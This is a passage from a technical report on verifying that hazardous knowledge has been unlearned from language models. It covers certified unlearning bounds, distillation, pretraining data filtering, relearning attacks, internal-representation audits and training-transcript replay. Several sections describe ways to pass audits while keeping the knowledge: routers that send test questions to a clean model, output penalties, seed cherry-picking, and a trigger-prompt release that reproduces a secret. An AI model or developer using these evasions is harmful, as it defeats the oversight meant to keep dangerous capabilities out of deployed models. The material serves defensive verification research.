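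| Distilling an unlearned model into a new one | The new model learned only from the old model's outputs on the recorded texts |
| Certified unlearning | The result is statistically close to that of a reference procedure that did not use the forget set |
| Retraining without the forget set | The forget set had no influence on the weights |

### Retraining from scratch

A confirmed retraining run rules out any influence of the forget set, so the verifier doesn't need to test the model for it. But the model may still have learned the same facts from other documents.

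The verifier also has to check where the retained data came from. If the retained data include text that the original model wrote, the forget set may have influenced the new model through that text.

A retraining run is also usually too long to replay in full, and a verifier who checks only a sample of the steps may miss a few batches that contain the text to be forgotten.

### The definition of certified unlearning

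Certified unlearning starts from the trained model, like gradient ascent, but comes with a proof about the result. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, define it by comparison with a reference procedure $\bar{A}$ that never sees the forget set. An unlearning procedure $U$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every forget set $D_f$ and every set $O$ of possible models,

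$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\bar{A}(D \setminus D_f) \in O] + \delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The probabilities come from the randomness of the procedures. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that the two procedures produce more similar distributions of models, and exact retraining achieves zero for both.

The set $O$ can be any property of a model, such as answering a particular question correctly. Suppose a model from the reference procedure answers a four-option question correctly with probability 0.25, and $\delta$ is small enough to ignore. The probability for the unlearned model is then at most

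$$e^{1} \times 0.25 \approx 0.68 \quad \text{at } \varepsilon = 1, \qquad e^{0.1} \times 0.25 \approx 0.28 \quad \text{at } \varepsilon = 0.1.$$

A bound of 0.68 looks nearly useless, since Zephyr-7B scored only 65.5% on the biosecurity questions before any unlearning. But the definition also covers results on many questions at once, and there it is much stricter. If the reference model guesses independently on 100 such questions, it gets 50 or more right less than once in a million times. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the unlearned model does so with a probability of at most

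$$e \times 10^{-6} + 10^{-5} \approx 0.000013.$$

So even at $\varepsilon = 1$, a certified model is very unlikely to keep a whole body of knowledge that the reference lacks, although it might keep a single fact.

The definition doesn't require the model to be useful, so a procedure that sets every weight to zero satisfies it perfectly. It also allows the unlearned model to contain any information that the reference model contains, including hazardous facts from the retained data.

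### Why later training cannot undo the guarantee

Hsu and colleagues state that this kind of closeness survives any later processing of the models. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model in some fixed way, and let $O$ be the set of models that would output a certain fact after this fine-tuning. The definition applies to any set of models, including $O$. So if the same fine-tuning makes the reference model output the fact 30% of the time, it makes the unlearned model do so at most about 33% of the time at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

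Gradient ascent gives no such protection. In the three-weight model, one training step on the first fact always raised the probability of the correct answer to the second from 0.50 to 0.88, but never did so in a model that had not learned the second fact. No finite $\varepsilon$ can account for that difference, so $\delta$ would have to be 1, which guarantees nothing.

The guarantee holds whatever texts the attacker uses, including the forget set, because the reference model would learn from them as well. But it assumes that the attacker does not have the original model, an earlier checkpoint or a record of the random noise. A transcript contains all of these, so the guarantee does not hold against anyone who obtains one.

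### How noisy fine-tuning earns a certificate

Proofs of this kind used to need assumptions that neural networks do not satisfy. For example, *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) assumes a strongly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. It also assumes that developers know the statistical distance between the original data and the substitute data used for unlearning, though in practice they have to estimate it.

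Koloskova and colleagues make no assumptions about the shape of the loss or about how the developer trained the original model. Their main method works as follows:

1. Shrink the original weights, if necessary, so that their total length is at most $C_0$.
2. Compute the gradient on a batch of retained data and shrink it to a length of at most $C_1$.
3. Take a training step with this gradient, pull all the weights slightly towards zero, and add random noise to each weight.
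4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of steps $T$.
5. Continue with ordinary fine-tuning on the retained data.

The shrinking in steps 1 and 2 is called clipping. In symbols,

$$w_0 = \Pi_{C_0}(\hat{w}), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma\big(\Pi_{C_1}(g_t) + \lambda w_t\big) + \xi_{t+1},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the original model, $\Pi_C$ is clipping to length $C$, $g_t$ is the gradient, $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ sets the pull towards zero, and $\xi_{t+1}$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Unlike in gradient ascent, the forget set never enters the run.

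The proof imagines a second run that starts from a model retrained without the forget set and then follows the same five steps. This is the reference procedure, and nobody has to carry it out. Without the pull towards zero, the argument goes like this:

1. Both runs start within a distance $C_0$ of zero, so they start at most $2C_0$ apart.
2. Each clipped gradient moves the weights by at most $\gamma C_1$, so each step widens the gap by at most $2\gamma C_1$. After $T$ steps, the noise has to hide a total gap of at most $2C_0 + 2\gamma C_1 T$.
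3. Noise that has to hide a gap of length $a$ leaves a detectable difference proportional to $a^2/\sigma^2$.
4. The proof divides the total gap into $T$ equal parts and lets the noise at each step hide one part. Because the cost depends on the square of the length, hiding ten gaps of length 1 costs a tenth as much as hiding one gap of length 10.
5. Adding up the costs gives the amount of noise needed:

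$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9 \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 T}\,(C_0 + C_1 \gamma T)^2$$

Extra steps help at first because they spread the noise out, but each one also adds to the gap. The best number of steps is $C_0/(\gamma C_1)$.

The ordinary fine-tuning at the end needs no noise because it counts as post-processing, as long as it doesn't use the forget set or the original model.

### The cost in accuracy

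Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on two very small image classifiers, one with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and one with 20,000 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. Removing a random tenth of the training images with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ took fewer than 100 noisy steps.

In the plotted CIFAR-10 run, the noise reduced accuracy almost to zero. Ordinary fine-tuning then restored it and overtook retraining after about one pass through the data. Across the CIFAR-10 runs, the method needed 10 passes to reach 40% accuracy and 23 to reach 50%, while retraining needed 18 and 30. Tightening $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 noticeably lowered accuracy.

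They also tried a larger network, ResNet-18, but removed data only from a small set of final layers. The rest of the network had been trained on public images and stayed frozen, so it held nothing from the forget set. The method saved less training here. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, it reached 60% accuracy after 32 passes, while retraining took 34.

A developer could do something similar with a language model only if the frozen part had never learned the hazardous material. In the running example, the model learned that material during its original training, and the knowledge could be anywhere in the model.

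The method adds too much noise to be used as it stands on a model with seven billion weights. With 300 steps, the best settings for that number of steps, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about $1.2\,C_0$. The noise on $d$ weights has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which for seven billion weights is roughly 100,000 times $C_0$, while the model's weights have a length of at most $C_0$. A strong pull towards zero reduces the noise that the proof requires, but it also shrinks the original weights until little of the model is left. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that the number of weights makes their method hard to scale.

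Accuracy can fail to return even in much smaller models. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image model with a more modern design. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 more steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Can a certified method beat retraining?

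Dolgova and Stich argue that this trade-off comes from the kind of guarantee. The proof uses only the fact that both starting models lie within the clipping radius, so it holds equally well if one of them has random weights. Suppose noisy fine-tuning from the trained model reaches good accuracy in $T$ steps and fails only 5% of the time. Starting from random weights, the same procedure fails with a probability of at most

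$$e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.05 + 2\delta \approx 0.14 \quad \text{at } \varepsilon = 1.$$

So in at least 86% of attempts, training from random weights on the retained data would reach the same accuracy in the same number of steps. That is retraining, so if $T$ were much smaller than the number of steps retraining needs, the developer would have found a faster way to retrain.

Dolgova and Stich call this a structural tension and do not claim a strict impossibility. The argument assumes that reaching the target 86% of the time takes about as long as reaching it 95% of the time, which may not hold for every model. It also assumes that the number of steps does not depend on the starting weights.

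This seems to conflict with the savings that Koloskova and colleagues report, but their plotted CIFAR-10 run suggests an explanation. They infer from its fast recovery that the noisy steps leave some useful information from the original model. But with their settings, each noisy step also halves the weights, so 30 steps shrink the original weights by a factor of about a billion. The noise added at each step also has a larger norm than those weights had at the start. Almost nothing of the original model can have survived. The recovery was probably fast because the noise happened to give a better starting point than the usual random initialization. Starting the same noisy steps from random weights would test this.

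The proof would require less noise if it compared only the original model and the retrained one. Dolgova and Stich therefore replace the worst-case distance $2C_0$ with an estimate of the distance between these two models. They also add noise to one part of the weights at a time, so that the noise does less damage at each step. When they deleted one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, their method reached 83.4% test accuracy in under a minute, while retraining reached 86.1% in 46 minutes.

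The improvement weakens the certificate, because the guarantee now depends on the estimate being right. The estimate came from training ten pairs of models with and without the deleted data, using the same random choices for both models in a pair. For a large language model, this would take far more compute than the single retraining the developer wants to avoid, though one estimate might serve for many similar requests. The distance may also be large. Jia and colleagues found that two long training runs can end almost as far apart as unrelated models even when the data, order and starting weights are identical.

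If a better estimate is later found to be larger, the developer does not have to repeat the run, because Dolgova and Stich show how to calculate the weaker guarantee that the same run provides. A verifier with a replayed transcript could also do this calculation, since the calculation uses the recorded settings. The verifier would still have to check the mathematics. Dolgova and Stich corrected a small error in the earlier proof by Koloskova and colleagues, though the error did not affect the proof's main conclusions.

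### Residual knowledge under a certificate

The residual knowledge that Hsu and colleagues found near forgotten images, and their proof that some disagreement with a retrained model is inevitable, might seem to show that certificates fail. The proof does cover certified procedures, but its lower bound on the probability of disagreement is never more than

$$\frac{2\delta}{1 - e^{-\varepsilon}},$$

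which is about 0.00003 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. With those values, the theorem guarantees almost no disagreement.

A certificate does limit this kind of leak, because the definition covers any property of a model, including whether it recognises some slightly altered version of a given photograph. Residual knowledge, by contrast, compares one unlearned model with one retrained model. Two honestly retrained models would also differ on some altered photographs, so measuring how much of the difference comes from incomplete unlearning requires comparing it with the difference between two retrained models.

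The experiments give a better reason to be cautious about the word "certified". Hsu and colleagues tested noisy gradient descent, a method for which other researchers have proven guarantees under assumptions about the loss. They used a simple classifier to guess whether images had been in the training data. On the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, it failed 22.5% of the time for the retrained model but only 3.7% of the time for the unlearned one. A proven guarantee can have an $\varepsilon$ too large to be useful, or depend on assumptions the network does not meet. A verifier therefore needs to know $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the assumptions behind the proof.

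### The developer must not choose the noise

Replay proves much more when the developer uses a suitable certified procedure. The verifier can check that the developer clipped the weights and gradients, added noise of the right size at every step and kept the forget set out of every batch. Together with the procedure's proof, these checks meet both of Thudi and colleagues' conditions: a suitable procedure and correct execution.

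But the proof is about all the noise the procedure might have drawn, while a transcript shows the noise from one run. A developer could make 1,000 runs with different seeds and submit the one whose model kept the most hazardous knowledge. That transcript would be genuine, its noise would look random, and replay would succeed. If one run has a property with probability at most $p$, the probability that at least one of $N$ runs has it is at most $Np$. In the example with 100 questions, $p$ was 0.000013. With 1,000 runs the bound rises to about 1.3%, and with 100,000 it exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the probability.

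Even an honest developer can lose the guarantee by repeating a run with several seeds and keeping the best model, as researchers often do. The guarantee covers only a single run, and each extra run gives the developer another noisy version of the original model to choose from.

Someone other than the developer therefore has to supply the seed, after the developer has committed to the starting weights, data, code and settings. The seed must also stay secret afterwards. In the simplest certified method, the developer clips the weights and adds noise once. Anyone who knows the seed can generate the same noise and subtract it, recovering the original model except for its scale. A short seed is also risky, because an attacker could try every value, only about 4.3 billion for a 32-bit seed, until one gives a working model.

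The verifier should replay the final fine-tuning too, even though it adds no noise. The developer still has the original model at that stage and could use it to put the removed knowledge back. A tight tolerance also matters here, since no later noise would mask a small change to the weights.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

A developer who can't get a usable certificate for a language model might consider procedures that do well in relearning experiments. One is distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of an existing model, the teacher. Companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper models.

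*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* begins with an experiment that tests whether perfect behaviour is enough:

1. The researchers trained a language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text. Korean was the ability to remove.
2. They trained a second model, the oracle, on the English text only.
3. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically.
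4. They trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the oracle in the same way.
5. They then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, with several learning rates.

The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights learned it at about the same speed as the oracle. A similar experiment, in which the models had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same pattern. The two students had learned to give nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning came from their starting weights. Many relearning tests lack a control like the oracle.

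Because nobody has an oracle to imitate in practice, the researchers unlearned Korean with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model maximally uncertain about the forget text, then distilled the result into a student with random weights. The student always relearned Korean more slowly than the unlearned model did, and some students came close to a model trained without Korean.

The three-weight model shows why this can work. After its gate has closed, it gives both answers a probability of 0.5, so a student trained only on these outputs cannot learn that $w_2$ is $-2$. But if gradient ascent has pushed the gate to $-1$, the teacher gives the wrong answer 88% of the time, and the student will learn the reversed answers, which still carry the information. The result therefore depends on how well the teacher was unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation helped RMU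 less than the other methods. The RMU teacher still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, while the best teacher scored 1.3% and 80%.

Replaying a distillation run can therefore prove more than replaying gradient ascent. If the student started from random weights and every step used only the teacher's outputs on the recorded texts, then any knowledge in the student came from those texts and outputs. The replay does not prove that the outputs contained none of the hazardous facts in the teacher's weights, but a verifier can examine a set of outputs more easily than billions of weights.

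A full distillation run is expensive, because it amounts to training a new model. The researchers also propose a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model with noise and then repairs it by distillation. The student starts from

$$w_{\text{student}} = (1 - \alpha)\,w_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ ranges from 0 for no damage to 1 for complete replacement. In the small-scale tasks, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The method improved resistance on the WMDP benchmark too. However, unless $\alpha$ is 1, the student inherits some of the old weights, so a replay no longer shows that everything it knows came from the texts and the teacher's outputs.

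### Filtering the data before training

The other procedure with good experimental support is to keep the hazardous material out of the original training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, which was filtered for some models and not for others. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, about the size of the model in the running case.

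The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for key terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers in the WMDP forget set. A document that contains at least two of these terms goes to the second stage, a small trained classifier that decides whether to remove it. The two stages together took less than 1% as much computation as training. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document that contains at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

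The filtered models did poorly on the WMDP biology questions, but their other abilities showed no measurable loss. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The models were substantially resistant to this training, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo methods that alter a finished model. Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used to train the models originally, so an attacker with a much larger budget might succeed.

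Filtering amounts to retraining without the forget set, except that a filter chooses the set. A verifier who replays the filter and the training run can confirm that the removed documents had no influence on the model. The verifier cannot learn from the replay how many relevant documents the filter missed, which is why the fine-tuning results matter. The developer in the running case would also have to discard the existing model and train a new one.

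The filtered models could still use hazardous information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, helped prevent this. None of the combinations of defenses they tested withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the missing information in the prompt.

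## What tests of the resulting model can add

A verifier who cannot tell from the procedure whether the hazardous knowledge is gone can still examine the final weights. If someone gets the model to state a hazardous fact that nobody supplied and that is too specific to guess, the fact was in the weights and the claim to have removed it is false. If nobody manages to, the verifier knows only that these tests did not bring out such a fact.

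When a test finds no remaining knowledge, the reason is often that the test was too narrow. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), every unlearning method in the comparison looked worse once the questions covered more ways of asking for the same knowledge. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one criterion for successful unlearning and failed another, and point out that a developer can choose which results to show.

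### Testing the tests

To find out how often a test misses hidden knowledge, researchers can run it on models whose knowledge they control. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, did this with invented facts:

1. They continued the training of an open language model on eight made-up facts mixed with Wikipedia text. Four of the facts were to be forgotten later and four were to be kept.
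2. They built a retrained reference by repeating the same training without the four facts to be forgotten.
3. They applied several unlearning methods, with many settings, to the model that knew all eight facts.
4. They repeated this with nine models of 360 million to 1.7 billion weights, using five random seeds for each. This gave 45 cases and 820 unlearned models.

The facts to be kept make the task realistic, because without them a developer could unlearn perfectly by restoring the checkpoint from before the extra training.

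Researchers often judge an unlearned model by how closely it matches a retrained reference on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung found that models that did well on this measure still retained the facts they were supposed to forget. On reworded versions of those facts, the models' average loss was 2.82 lower than on facts no model had learned, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high.

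They therefore designed a screen that uses only new phrasings. For each fact $x$, it compares the loss under the unlearned model $C$ with the loss under the base model $M_0$, which never learned any of the invented facts:

$$\Delta(x) = \mathcal{L}_C(x) - \mathcal{L}_{M_0}(x)$$

The screen calculates this value for the facts targeted for unlearning and for other invented facts that none of the models was trained on. If unlearning removed the targeted facts, the two groups should have similar values. If the targeted facts have clearly lower values, the model still contains some information about them, and the screen rejects it.

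With four forgotten facts and four comparison facts, the screen could not reject any model, however much the model knew. The most extreme ranking, with all four forgotten facts at the bottom, arises by chance once in $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ times. Because the screen tested up to 20 models at once, it needed a result with a chance of at most 1 in 400 before it could reject anything, so it passed all 820 models. With 16 comparison facts, the most extreme ranking has a chance of 1 in 4,845, and the screen rejected 498 of the same 820 models.

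Yang and Yeung then ran the improved screen, with phrasings they had kept sealed until then, on models whose true state they knew:

| Model | Correct verdict | Cases with the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Knows all eight facts | Reject | 45 of 45 |
| Retrained reference | Accept | 44 of 45 |
| Knows the facts, but a router sends questions about them to the base model | Reject | 35 of 45 |
| Knows the facts, but a fixed penalty lowers the scores of the answers | Reject | 17 of 45 |

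A pass is weak evidence against a kind of hiding that the test often misses. Suppose a verifier thinks it equally likely that a developer removed the facts or hid them with a router. The reference passed in 44 cases and the router in 10, so after a pass the probability of a router falls from 50% to $10/54$, or about 19%. If the alternative is a fixed penalty, which passed in 28 cases, its probability falls only to $28/72$, or about 39%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the 45 cases are not a random sample of the models a verifier will meet.

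### A certificate that the reference failed

The screen can only reject models, so Yang and Yeung also tried to build a certificate that would confirm good unlearning. To get the certificate, a model had to pass the screen and have a loss of at most 0.5 on the facts to be kept. They also retrained it on the forgotten facts and required its predictions on other text to come back to within 0.5 of those of the model that knew all eight facts.

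Only 3 of the 820 unlearned models met all these conditions, but the retrained reference met them in only 1 of the 45 cases, so this result does not count heavily against the unlearning methods. Even the original model, which had learned the facts to be kept and had never undergone unlearning, failed the limit on those facts in 41 cases. Its median loss on them was 1.20, well above the limit of 0.5. The retraining step also changed every model somewhat, including the one that already knew everything.

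38 unlearned models, in 15 of the 45 cases, met limits based on the reference's own scores and the variation among independent retrainings. But 29 of the 38 came from the Qwen family, which had the loosest limits because its retrainings varied most. When the tightest limits were applied to all models, 4 qualified.

Without a retrained reference model, a verifier may not know what score to expect from successful unlearning. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, the screen rejected every unlearned model because a model can partly guess the answers from the style of the other answers. The retrained reference had never seen the forgotten authors, yet its loss was about 0.5 to 2 on them, compared with about 8 on comparable new questions. A verifier who rejected a model for a loss below 8 would be blaming the developer for knowledge that would remain even after perfect retraining.

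### Why a fixed list of questions is not enough

The fixed penalty exposed a more basic limit, because a model that still held the knowledge could pass the tests. Yang and Yeung took the model that knew the facts and subtracted 10 from the score of each token in the forgotten answers before the model turned its scores into probabilities. This divides the odds of such a token by about 22,000 and leaves the stored knowledge untouched. In 12 of the 45 cases, the penalty happened to bring the answers close to the reference's level, and the model passed every *forward-only* test, meaning one that runs text through the model without retraining it or inspecting its weights.

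They explain this with what they call a finite-query impossibility argument. They do not write out a proof, but the reasoning is short. Let $Q$ be the finite list of inputs in the test, $M_{\text{ref}}$ a model without the knowledge and $M_{\text{know}}$ a model with it. Now define a third model:

$$M'(x) = \begin{cases} M_{\text{ref}}(x) & \text{if } x \in Q \\ M_{\text{know}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

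$M'$ gives the same output as the clean model on every input in the test, so any rule based on those outputs must give both models the same result. $M'$ still has all the hazardous knowledge available for any other question. The router in the table is a practical version of this construction.

The argument makes the strong assumptions that the verifier sees only outputs, has no retrained reference, fixes the questions in advance and accepts any model as a candidate. Yang and Yeung say that certification might still be possible with access to the weights, a known training process, a restricted class of methods, or random or adaptive questions.

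Replay provides several of these. In the running case, the verifier has the weights and knows that the final model came from 300 recorded gradient steps. To attach a router, a developer would have to add it to the recorded code or serve the model through a separate program. The verifier can also choose questions at random after receiving the transcript. But replay does not rule out suppression, which ordinary gradient steps can produce, as in the model with three weights.

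Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, found a similar gap in audits based on loss, which measure the probability a model assigns to a text when processing it from the beginning. They built a release that reproduced a secret verbatim after one reserved trigger prompt, though the usual audits rated it clean. Setting this up requires control over training and, in their example, over how the model is served. A verifier with a transcript could look for trigger prompts in the recorded data and test the replayed weights directly, without going through the developer's servers.

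### Evidence from inside the model

*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) ranks checking a model's answers as the weakest form of assurance and argues for examining its internal representations. Two other methods from 2026 show how much this can add.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compare the model before and after unlearning. For each weight $w_i$ and a collection of texts $T$, they measure how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the weight:

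$$s_i(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in T}\Big[\big(\partial \mathcal{L}(w; x) / \partial w_i\big)^2\Big]$$

They then treat these numbers as a vector and calculate how far it has moved, as a percentage of its original length. They repeat this for the forget texts, texts from the same field whose content the model should retain, and general text. If an update affected only the hazardous knowledge, the percentage for the forget texts would be much larger than the other two.

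On an eight-billion-weight Llama model and the WMDP material, RMU changed the measure by 7.05% on the hazardous texts it was meant to forget, 6.04% on neighbouring texts about harmless biology and computing, and 0.24% on general text. It therefore affected the neighbouring texts nearly as much as the hazardous ones.

Ataee and Triantafillou also gave 11 unlearned versions of this model the same amount of further training. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Three methods had barely changed the model, and the same training improved those versions by less than one point. A model of this size gets many WMDP questions wrong even without unlearning, so if the training had been teaching new answers, those versions should have improved too. Most of RMU's gain therefore probably came from knowledge still in the weights, although the questions the original model got wrong may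 be harder to learn.

Across the 11 versions, the shift on the forget texts had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained, so versions that shifted more tended to regain more. Much of this correlation probably comes from the versions that had barely changed, which had lost no accuracy and so had none to regain. Among the methods that did change the model, an adaptive variant of RMU caused a smaller shift than ordinary RMU but regained more accuracy (0.30). The measure seems better at distinguishing altered models from unaltered ones than at distinguishing removal from suppression. Ataee and Triantafillou also say that a large shift does not prove removal.

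Their results also show one way a relearning test can mislead. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference or a third method regained at most 0.012. These methods had also changed the models' responses to general text by 11% to 15% and badly damaged their general accuracy, so the low recovery doesn't establish that the knowledge was removed. A verifier should therefore check that a model which fails to relearn hazardous facts can still learn other things.

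Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, need only the finished model. They take a question about a concept, replace the identifying names with others, and subtract the activations for the altered question $a_i$ from those for the original $q_i$:

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i)$$

The subtraction should cancel what the two questions have in common, such as their grammar. The remaining differences should point in similar directions across many questions if the model contains knowledge of the concept, and scatter if it does not.

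In ten language models, these differences were far more closely aligned for Harry Potter, which all the models had learned about, than for the invented authors in TOFU, which none of them had. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while TOFU is about many separate people, and this may explain part of the contrast, though Peleg and colleagues obtained a similar result with Star Wars.

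The method detected a clear case of suppression. After gradient ascent on a Llama 3 model, its answers no longer overlapped at all with the ones it was supposed to forget, yet the geometry was almost the same as before unlearning. The developer could have recorded that run faithfully, and a verifier who only asked the model questions would have seen nothing wrong.

A scattered pattern is harder to interpret. Across 44 or 45 unlearned models, more scatter went with less recovery when the attacker put examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51). With related measures of scatter, more scatter went with more recovery when the attack searched for a special string of characters (+0.45) or altered the activations directly (+0.48). RMU can also produce scatter just by scrambling the activations. Scattered differences after unlearning therefore don't confirm a developer's claim, although aligned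 ones are a good reason to doubt it.

### An audit that can refute a guarantee

The tests so far examine one model. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* tests the procedure, by running it many times and estimating the $\varepsilon$ from the definition of certified unlearning:

1. The auditor divides the data that might be forgotten into batches and picks half of them at random.
2. The auditor trains a model on the retained data and the chosen batches, then unlearns the chosen batches.
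3. From the finished model, the auditor guesses which batches were in the training data.
4. After many rounds, the auditor converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$.

The conversion is easiest to see with two batches and $\delta = 0$. If the procedure really achieves $\varepsilon$, both possible unlearned models are within $\varepsilon$ of the same reference and so within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. The auditor can then be right with a probability of at most

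$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{2\varepsilon}}.$$

If the auditor is right 95% of the time over very many rounds, $e^{2\varepsilon}$ must be at least 19, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 1.47. This would refute a developer's claim that $\varepsilon = 1$. If the auditor is right only half the time, the lower bound is zero, and every value of $\varepsilon$ remains possible, because a better auditor might have guessed right more often.

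The audit can therefore refute a guarantee but cannot confirm one. For the noisy fine-tuning method of Koloskova and colleagues, it gave a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ of roughly zero for every target tested, including $\varepsilon = 10^5$. A guarantee with $\varepsilon = 10^5$ allows the probability of any outcome to grow by a factor of $e^{100{,}000}$, so it offers no practical protection. Either the method does much better than its proof requires or the auditor's attack was weak, and a bound of zero doesn't show which. The set-up also could not have refuted a guarantee with a large $\varepsilon$. It used six batches, which allow 20 possible choices, and 100 rounds, so by the audit's formula even 100 correct guesses would have shown only that $\varepsilon$ was above about 3.2.

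The refutations are much more informative. One method has a proof that assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. The audit put the method's $\varepsilon$ above 142 on a network for the CIFAR-100 photographs. Gradient ascent followed by training on the retained data scored about 80 on the same photographs but only 0.17 on a model of Shakespeare's text. Someone who had seen only the Shakespeare result could have concluded that this method was excellent.

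The audit takes a lot of computation. The auditor needs 50 practice runs for each of the 20 choices before the 100 rounds on six batches, so a single setting takes about 1,100 rounds of training and unlearning. That is possible for a small image classifier, but the original training of a model with seven billion weights can't be repeated that many times.

### What a transcript adds to testing

The transcript includes the original model, so the verifier can confirm that the original model knew a fact before crediting the developer with removing it. The verifier can also measure changes inside the model.

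*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes that users should be able to verify deletion by comparing the original and unlearned models to see whether forget texts stand out from retained ones. But the paper's method creates a clear difference by training for it after the unlearning. The comparison can show that the developer did something specific to the forget texts, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because suppression would produce such a difference too.

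The transcript also helps the verifier attack the model. According to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), finding an efficient way to make a model relearn depends on knowing the unlearning algorithm and the forget data, and models tend to need fewer examples to recover the knowledge when the relearning data have the same format as the unlearning data. The transcript contains all of this information, so a failed attack by a verifier who has used it is stronger evidence that the knowledge is gone than a failed attack by an outsider.

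Most importantly, the verifier can rerun the procedure on other facts with exactly the recorded settings. Published results for a method are a poor substitute because they can depend heavily on the settings. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared RMU with another method on a model that processes images and text. RMU performed clearly better at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but the other method performed far better at $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

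In the running case, the verifier could proceed like this:

1. After receiving the transcript, invent several hundred harmless facts about made-up organisms and computer programs, written in the style of the forget set.
2. Train one copy of the original model on these facts. Train a control copy in the same way but without the facts to be forgotten.
3. Add texts that state some of those facts to the recorded forget set, and leave others out of it.
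4. Run the recorded 300 steps on both copies.
5. Retrain both copies on some of the forgotten facts and test them on the rest.

If the tested facts come back in the treated copy but not in the control, the procedure left them in the weights. Relearning tests on real knowledge have no such control. The facts left out of the forget set show whether unlearning reaches knowledge that the forget texts do not state. This matters because the real forget set is only a stand-in for its domain.

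The unlearning itself would take about 40 minutes per copy at the speed given earlier for RMU, so the verifier could repeat the experiment several times. It would also help to build a few copies that deliberately hide the facts, with a router or a penalty, and check how many the tests catch. The results would describe the recorded procedure, not the released weights, because each rerun has a slightly different starting model and forget set.

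### From planted facts to real ones

The verifier plants facts by fine-tuning, but the model learned the hazardous knowledge during its original training. *PULSE* (2025) points out that common benchmarks, including TOFU, test only facts added by fine-tuning, and that removing knowledge learned in the original training may be a very different task.

Chew and colleagues paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones, then fine-tuned two models on the invented items. They used negative preference optimization to unlearn both kinds under identical settings. Accuracy on the invented items dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly.

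They also give a theoretical reason. A developer can undo fine-tuning without losing other knowledge by going back to the earlier weights, but no such earlier version exists for what a model learned in its original training. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model must lose some of its other knowledge when such knowledge is removed. The experiment used models that handle images, and it measured the models' answers, not whether the knowledge could be recovered.

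Deeb and Roger's results suggest that the difference between fine-tuned and original knowledge also affects recovery in text-only models. Two of their methods seemed to remove fine-tuned birthdays but left most facts from the original training recoverable. A verifier who relied on planted birthdays would have approved both methods and wrongly concluded that the original facts were gone too. *TRIAGE* reports that most unlearning runs on TOFU barely changed its internal measure, which would make sense if fine-tuned facts need only a small change to undo.

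The experiment on planted facts is also one-sided. If the recorded 300 steps cannot remove facts that the verifier added last week, they are unlikely to remove knowledge the model learned from thousands of documents. Before drawing that conclusion, the verifier would have to rule out simpler explanations, such as having trained the planted facts in much more firmly than the real ones. The hazardous facts may well remain even if the planted ones disappear.

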